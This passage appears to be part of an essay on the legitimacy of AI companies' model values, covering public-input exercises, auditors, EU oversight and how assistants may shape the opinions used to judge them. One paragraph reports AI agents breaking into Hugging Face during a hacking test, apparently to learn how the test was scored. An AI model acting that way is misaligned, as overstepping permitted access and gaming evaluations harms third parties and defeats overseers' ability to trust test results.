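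The organisers recruited about 1,000 Americans. They wanted a sample roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

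Participants could propose statements as well as rate them. The organisers supplied some statements to start the discussion and removed others that were hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or technically unworkable. They then selected statements with support across different groups of voters and reworded them as principles that a model could use to compare two answers. Participants did not vote on the finished document.

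Saffron Huang and colleagues described the experiment in a 2024 paper. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on a constitution that Anthropic had written. The two documents overlapped by about half. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

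That model was an experiment, and Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for Claude. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the project, on respect for the rights of disabled people. Its 2026 constitution replaced the earlier list of principles altogether. So the participants came close to authorial control over a research model, but Anthropic decided which of their ideas went into the model that customers used.

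### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI has a similar programme called collective alignment. Before the Model Spec revision of February 2025, it ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI credited these studies with some of the changes but accepted that they did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a larger exercise, again with about 1,000 participants. They lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI chose people who varied widely in age, background and experience with AI, but a sample of about 1,000 people who read English does not represent the world's population.

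Each participant considered between five and twenty requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers, and saw four possible replies to each. OpenAI used a model to write three replies that covered a range of realistic opinions, and its GPT-4o model supplied the fourth. Participants ranked the replies, explained the ranking, scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own. They never read the Model Spec, and OpenAI chose the requests, so OpenAI kept agenda power.

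To compare the rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies using the document. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI took the result as broad support for the Spec. But the figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the document, and OpenAI concedes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation.

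OpenAI then turned the disagreements into draft amendments in two ways. A researcher read the participants' answers and suggested changes, and a model separately looked for patterns and kept the changes that would make the Ranker agree more closely with the participants. The researcher saw that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but the automated method could handle far more participants.

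The drafts went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who adopted some, put off others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. The company had warned that it was less likely to accept changes to the rules with the most authority. Its reviewers also considered dangers that participants did not have to weigh, such as mass political persuasion. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the amendments expressed what they had meant, and it lists this among the study's limitations.

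OpenAI added some of the amendments to the Model Spec on 12 September 2025. According to the release notes, collective alignment led to several improvements to the sections on safety limits and truthfulness. The update's larger changes had other origins. In March 2026 OpenAI still said it was investing in collective alignment.

| | Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Collective alignment, 2025 |
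|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| Could they propose rules? | Yes, for other participants to vote on | Only indirectly, through reasons and criteria |
| What changed | An experimental model, then one principle for Claude | Several passages of the Model Spec |
| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI |

### Evaluators and auditors

Outside examiners have more expertise than a member of the public and can sometimes see more than the company publishes. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, who examine a developer's models and safeguards from within the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. No law requires either company to keep its promise, so the companies can decide whom to let in, and a user has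 no right to call for an evaluation.

An investigation from the previous month illustrates what outside evaluators can examine. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning and concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Work like this can reveal that a model is pursuing something its developer did not intend. METR was not asking whether the developer intended the right things, which is a separate question.

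Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to press reports, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies signed voluntarily and nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it gives the public no legal right to demand an audit. An auditor of internal controls would ordinarily check whether a company follows its procedures, and a company could follow them while training its models on values that most people reject.

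The 2025 text of California's Assembly Bill 1405 would create a public registry where AI auditors must enrol before carrying out audits that state law requires. Anyone could report an enrolled auditor for misconduct, but the registry would not require an audit of any particular model or set the values auditors should judge it by.

A separate California law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Members of the public can also report these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a chatbot's slanted answers about abortion, for example, would not qualify. The attorney general can seek penalties if a developer breaks the law.

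### The European Commission

The European Union has the strongest powers over these companies. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

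The European Commission comes closer than the other outside bodies to examining a model's values. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed a voluntary code of practice under which developers of the most powerful models tell the Commission's AI Office which principles a model is meant to follow, how it should rank them against its instructions, and what it should refuse to do. The Commission can use this information when judging whether a model creates serious risks, such as large-scale manipulation. But the AI Act does not give it a general power to replace lawful values with ones that it or the public would prefer.

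The commissioners who decide are appointed, but they have some connection with voters because national governments nominate them and the elected European Parliament approves them as a body. The Commission also selects a panel of independent scientists, who can prompt an evaluation by formally alerting the AI Office to a dangerous model.

Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about its provider. Ordinary people have a weaker route. Anyone who believes that an AI system breaks the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. A complaint can alert officials to a problem, but it does not entitle the complainant to an evaluation of the underlying model.

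The table below applies Pettit's distinction between authorial and editorial control to these channels. Where a channel is only advisory, the company can ignore the result.

| Channel | Kind of power | Binding or advisory | How people get their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who write the constitution or the Model Spec | Authorial | Binding on the company's training, once approved | Appointed by the company |
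| Experts who commented on Claude's constitution | Editorial | Advisory | Consulted by Anthropic |
| Public comments on the Model Spec | Mainly editorial | Advisory | Open to anyone |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Authorial for a research model | Advisory for Claude | Recruited to resemble US adults |
| Collective alignment | Mainly editorial | Advisory | Recruited by OpenAI |
| Embedded evaluators | Editorial, on safety | Advisory | Admitted by the company |
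| Auditors under the White House accord | Editorial, on internal controls | Not legally binding | Appointed |
| Auditors in California's proposed registry | Editorial, on compliance | Depends on the law requiring the audit | Enrolled with the state |
| European Commission | Editorial, on legal duties and serious risks | Binding | Appointed, with parliamentary approval of commissioners |

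## Whether the critiques weaken contestation as a ground of legitimacy for AI values

It might not matter much that AI companies write their models' values themselves if they only wrote down what the public already believed. But even a careful survey may not show what the public already believed, because many of the people who answer it also ask AI systems for advice, and the advice may have influenced their answers. A company that trained its model on the results could therefore be wrong to say that the values belonged to the public.

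### The circularity problem

The circularity problem is that public values cannot independently justify a power that has helped to shape them. Suppose an assistant usually advises people in their forties to put their careers ahead of caring for elderly parents. Over ten years, the share of the public who agree rises from 40 to 55 per cent, mainly because so many people have taken the assistant's advice. The company then runs a survey, finds that a majority agrees and trains its next model to give the same advice. It can truthfully say that the model reflects public values, but it can't use the survey as independent evidence that it chose well, or that it had any right to choose, because its own product helped to create the majority.

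The new majority's agreement no longer provides a separate check on the company. The majority may still be sincere, and even right, since the assistant could have given people good reasons they had not considered.

Experiments show that this kind of influence is possible. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) had Americans read ChatGPT's advice on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions, and readers tended to agree with whichever argument they saw, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. About four in five denied that the advice had influenced them. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.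 Both experiments measured opinions straight away, so they don't show how long the effect lasts or how large it is across a society.

*Digital Domination* (2025) treats the influence of algorithms as a threat to republican freedom. It argues that they can affect what people think and how elections turn out, while states struggle to hold the companies behind them to account.

Careful reflection does not fully solve the problem. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that developers should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements. Someone who thinks hard about caring for her parents may well reject what an assistant told her, but she may also do that thinking with the assistant's help.

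### An answer drawn from Pettit

Parents, churches, newspapers and schools also shape the values by which people later judge them, and governments run many of the schools. If legitimacy required that a power had never influenced the people who accept it, no government would be legitimate. AI companies differ from these influences mainly in degree. A handful of them advise hundreds of millions of people in private conversations, where nobody else can hear the advice and argue with it. This should worry Pettit in particular, because his public reasons are supposed to come from open argument.

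Pettit did not design his theory for AI, but it suggests an answer. It defines domination as uncontrolled power, so whether people are dominated depends on whether they control that power now, wherever their values came from. A slave whose master has taught him to approve of slavery is still dominated because he has no control over his master, whereas a citizen who learned her values at a state school can be free if she can challenge the state and sometimes win. By the same reasoning, a company's values could be legitimate even though its products have influenced the public, if people can keep challenging those values and getting them changed.

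In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) treats continuing challenge as important to legitimacy but not sufficient for it. He cites Pettit in support of a "credible second look" for anyone who objects to an AI system's decision, but he also wants the rules to come from institutions that a political community already accepts as its own. By legitimacy he means a widespread belief that those in power have a right to it, whereas Pettit's standard is that people actually control the power. People can hold that belief without having any such control. Abiri cites research in China that found people thought better of government policies, even online censorship, when the policies had a legal form, although the law gave them no independent court in which to object. The circularity problem is worse for legitimacy in Abiri's sense, because an AI system that influences people's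 beliefs could also influence whether they believe its maker is entitled to run it.

The answer drawn from Pettit also has a weakness. If assistants have taught most people not to mind something, few will object, and the company will learn nothing from their silence. So even if everyone's values have been influenced, challenge depends on people having been influenced differently, so that somebody notices what others have learned not to mind. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, include access to alternative and independent information among the conditions for effective public challenge. They also think people must be able to organise, and that nobody should hold all the power inside a company.

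### When the company judges complaints against itself

Existing arrangements for contesting AI values fail Pettit's condition that someone other than the decision-maker must hear a challenge. A user who thinks ChatGPT's values are wrong can send OpenAI her comments, but OpenAI decides whether her objection is sound.

Companies have set up separate bodies, but these have often been insecure. Cohen and Suzor recount that Google dismantled an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members, and that Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after a change of owner. OpenAI's non-profit board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days because staff threatened to resign and investors pressed for his return. Cohen and Suzor fault the board for not explaining its decision clearly, which made it look arbitrary.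 The episode also shows that people who control a company's money and labour can defeat a supervisor with full legal authority.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms, is more like a court and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri thinks such a board can help legitimate how a company moderates speech, but can't justify the company's power to do so. He argues that review is only for show unless someone other than the provider decides what the reviewers may hear, the reviewers have a guaranteed right to see the records, and their decisions lead to visible changes.

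Suppose a user challenges a model's values by complaining that it presents only one side of the debate about assisted dying. Her own conversation proves little, because the model may answer differently tomorrow. She would need thousands of answers to similar questions, and perhaps the instructions the company used in training. Few individuals could collect this evidence, yet Cohen and Suzor find that most appeal procedures handle individual complaints and make little provision for groups.

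The Australian "robodebt" scandal shows what groups can achieve with better channels. From 2016 the government used an automated system to demand money from welfare recipients, often wrongly. Cohen and Suzor describe how complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage, a class action, an ombudsman, Senate committees and finally a Royal Commission exposed the scheme. The campaigners could show that the government had broken the law, but someone who dislikes an assistant's lawful advice about assisted dying has no comparable standard to rely on.

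An independent judge who applied the company's own document could find that a model had departed from its published values, but not that the values themselves were bad. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri 2024) therefore proposes both a constitution that the public helps to write and ratify, and an AI Court to interpret it. Anyone who believed a system had violated the constitution could sue, and the court's rulings would become precedents that companies would use to train later models. Abiri admits that remedies are difficult, since companies cannot constantly retrain the models people are already using. A successful challenger might have to wait until the next model for a remedy.

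Pettit's critics would fairly worry that lawyers and technical experts would probably fill this court. The case for limiting judges to requiring reasons and sending a rule back applies here too. But the lack of an independent judge is not an argument against Pettit, because he would also condemn it.

### Values that nobody wrote down

Pettit relies on elections to bring forward good policies that government has overlooked, but the public elects none of the people who write AI values. This is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to base the legitimacy of those values on contestation alone. If no company had a rule that its assistant should encourage lonely users to see other people, there would be no clause to appeal against. If companies also earned more when lonely users stayed online, they would be like officials in the setter model who want no change and so propose nothing.

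Competition for customers can partly substitute for elections, because a company that overlooks what people want may lose them to a rival. But customers don't have equal influence. Cohen and Suzor report that technology companies give more attention to groups that bring in a lot of revenue. People who don't use a product have even less influence, though the product may affect them through its users. Anthropic corrected an omission after its public experiment by adopting a suggested principle about the rights of disabled people, but it was free to ignore the suggestion.

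One reply is that elected legislatures can supply the missing authorship. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, argues that calls for broad public participation in AI governance are partly redundant because they overlap with existing structures. He also objects that participation uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, and he would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* also favours indirect democratic oversight, because participation can burden citizens heavily. But Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that eight common sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions.

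The reply is strong against the popular-sovereignty critique. Urbinati accepts that citizens can make law through representatives, so she can't object merely because most people never help to draft a model's values. Pettit could add that if a parliament can overrule the values a company gives its model but leaves them in place, the people partly control those values. This is true only if the parliament can in practice act and sometimes pays attention. But many people use models made in countries where they can't vote, and a small country may lack the means to make a foreign company comply.

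American law may also be an obstacle. Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* considers whether a law requiring companies to train models on publicly chosen principles would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but leaves the question open. A company might argue that the law forces it to speak, and cite the Supreme Court's 1943 ruling that schools could not force children to salute the flag. In 2014 a federal court in New York treated a search engine's choice of results as protected editorial judgment. Supporters of the law could draw on an older argument that the state may act to enrich public debate when private power distorts it.

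Urbinati's own theory gives another reason for caution, although she does not apply it to AI values in the works discussed here. She wants binding decisions and public opinion to stay distinct. If a parliamentary majority decided what assistants should tell voters about immigration or the budget, it would be using its lawmaking power to control the debate in which citizens judge it. She would therefore have reason to oppose laws that prescribe a model's political opinions, but to support laws that require companies to publish their models' values, hear complaints and respond to proposals. On contested political subjects, more public authorship could make the circularity problem worse, because the government would be shaping the opinions that keep it in office.

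Pettit is wary of voters' moral ideals for a different reason. He argues that if people vote on whether to legalise prostitution, many will decide by whether they approve of it, even though a regulated system might protect prostitutes better than a ban. He sees the same danger with addictive drugs. Voters might similarly forbid an AI assistant to tell someone about to take ecstasy how to reduce the risk. A legislature that had to consider the consequences might choose better, but elected politicians have an incentive to repeat what voters say they believe.

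These difficulties affect which decisions legislators should make, but some elected authorship is still needed because without legislators the public has nobody to hold responsible for an omission.

### Who the few are

McCormick would probably look first to founders and executives as the few in AI companies. Cohen and Suzor point out that several leading companies give founders and executives special powers to defeat votes by ordinary shareholders. Investors and large business partners also matter, as the attempt to dismiss Altman showed. The employees who write the documents matter too, though some of them may not be especially rich.

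If a body that oversees AI values excluded people by wealth, as McCormick's Tribunate would, it would still admit a junior employee who drafts a model's rules. Excluding people by role, as Michigan's redistricting commission does, would work better. The body could exclude AI companies' executives, employees, major investors and lobbyists, along with their close relatives.

Suppose a law let a hundred people, chosen by lot each year, make three proposals to every company with a widely used AI assistant. The company would have a year to adopt each proposal or defend its refusal before an elected legislature, which could then make the proposal binding. Cohen and Suzor warn that companies may leave contentious subjects out of their public consultations. The members of this assembly could raise those subjects themselves, for example by proposing a rule about lonely users.

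The proposal also fills a gap in Abiri's scheme for writing a public AI constitution. He recommends an hourglass-shaped process in which the public contributes ideas, a small group drafts the text in relative privacy, and the public ratifies it. The small group would consist of experts, policymakers and representatives of interested groups. A plebeian critic would object that ordinary people take part in every stage except the drafting. Citizens chosen by lot could join the drafters or write a rival text to give voters a choice.

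An assembly chosen by lottery also has limits here. Many of the people who understand these models best work for the companies, so independent advice would be hard to find. Members might also prepare by asking an AI assistant to explain the issues, which would recreate the circularity problem. It isn't obvious whom a hundred people should represent when a model has users in nearly every country. Such an assembly would give one public some power over the agenda, but it could not represent all the publics affected.

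Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that being heard is part of being treated as an equal, even when it doesn't improve the outcome. They cite an experiment in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. People thought the process was fairer when they could discuss and alter the division, although 80 per cent of the groups altered nothing. The finding fits Pettit's idea that having a power matters even when it isn't used. But Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may just have discovered that the algorithm's division was already the best available.

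### A majority that moves from 4 to 5

Equal authorship would not by itself solve the circularity problem. Imagine five citizens deciding how hard an assistant may press its own view when a user faces a personal decision. At 0 it only supplies facts, and at 10 it keeps arguing until the user agrees or leaves. After several years of using assistants that press their views, three of the five have become more comfortable with it:

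| | Preferred rule before | Preferred rule after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 |
| Chloe, the median citizen | 4 | 5 |
| Dev | 6 | 7 |
| Eva | 8 | 9 |

If anyone can propose a rule and each citizen votes for the nearest option, 4 wins at first. It gets the votes of Ana, Ben and Chloe against 5. After the change, 5 beats 4 by three votes to two because Chloe switches sides. Everyone still has an equal vote and an equal right to propose. The rule changed because the citizens' preferences did, so majority authorship has turned the assistants' influence into law.

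Urbinati could fairly reply that people often change their minds and that a democracy should follow them. If Chloe heard good arguments on both sides, nothing has gone wrong. If her assistant wore her down, the problem is how she formed her opinion, and Urbinati can object to that because she is concerned about who controls the media. But Urbinati's remedy would then have to include more than equal votes.

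Individual challenge works differently, because a tribunal doesn't count how many people agree with Ana. She can argue that an assistant set at 5 puts too much pressure on people who have just lost a husband or a job. Others can recognise that complaint as reasonable, and the company has to answer it. If its only defence is that most users now prefer 5, Ana can raise the circularity problem by presenting evidence that the company's own product changed their minds, and the tribunal can then give the preference less weight.

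Ana may still lose, because a tolerant test like Hickey's would probably accept both 4 and 5. A tribunal would be more likely to stop a move from 4 to 9. The fact that Ana hasn't changed her mind also doesn't show that she is right. In another case, the minority who haven't changed their minds might resent an assistant for treating immigrants with respect. Contestation gives them a hearing too, but the tribunal should reject their complaint if they can't support it with reasons that others share.

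The judges may also have changed their minds, since they use assistants too, and lawyers may use assistants to write the arguments that judges read. If the judges now think 5 is obviously right, Ana's complaint may sound eccentric to them. She will still get a hearing, but she will be less likely to succeed, and Pettit requires some prospect of success. His standard is especially vulnerable to this because a public reason is one that everyone expects everyone else to accept. If influence changes those expectations, it also changes the standard the tribunal uses to judge that influence.

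A dissent is much more likely if the judges haven't all learned from the same source, and a later challenger can build on a published dissent. Suppose three judges hear the case, and each has a 60 per cent chance of having come to find 5 obviously right. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one judge doesn't find 5 obviously right is about 78 per cent. If all three rely on the same assistant and react alike, it is only 40 per cent. Independence would not help Ana to win, since a majority of the judges would be against her about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if they all reacted alike.

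Earlier decisions could also help. Abiri's AI Court would record past cases and the reasons for deciding them, so Ana could ask what, apart from people's opinions, had changed since an earlier ruling in favour of 4. But old rulings can preserve old prejudices, so the court would need the power to overturn them. Contestation therefore has an advantage over majority rule only while some judges, precedents or challengers remain outside the influence that moved the majority, because neither procedure will detect a shift that everyone has shared.

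### Changing assistants

Ana could switch to an assistant that presses its views less. This is a good reply to many complaints, since a user who dislikes an assistant's tone doesn't need a tribunal to avoid it. It works less well when an employer chooses the assistant, when all the main assistants behave alike, or when users, like most of Krügel's participants, don't notice the influence.

Even if switching assistants were easy, Ana would still have the rule at 5, because she can change her own assistant but not Chloe's, and Chloe's vote decided the matter. An essay from New Global Politics similarly argues that giving more people access to AI does not democratize it, because democracy means having a fair and equal way to make collective decisions.

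Switching between competing assistants is a poor replacement for public challenge, but it does support it. If people use assistants with different values, the assistants are less likely to influence everyone in the same direction, and more people will be in a position to object.

### Power without police

Companies can also reply that they don't coerce anyone. A state can fine or imprison people who break its rules, while OpenAI can at most close their accounts. Himmelreich argues that the call to democratize AI is weakly grounded because it does not answer a demand for legitimation. One could defend this claim by saying that only those who use force on people need to justify their authority in this way.

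But domination need not involve force or the state. Pettit counts misleading people as interference, so an assistant that systematically slanted its advice would be interfering on its maker's behalf, while one that declined to write a poem would not. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whose work Abiri discusses, calls such systems "automatic authorities" because they substantially determine what people may know and have, and what their options will be. He argues that those who design and deploy them owe people an explanation good enough to judge whether that power is legitimate.

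The absence of coercion still affects how much control people need. Abiri would require public rule-making only for systems that meaningfully affect speech, access to opportunities, or legal and administrative decisions, and would accept publication and registration for others. On that approach, a company could decide by itself how cheerful its assistant should sound, but would need much stronger public authority to decide how the assistant describes the parties in an election or helps an official assess a disability benefit claim.
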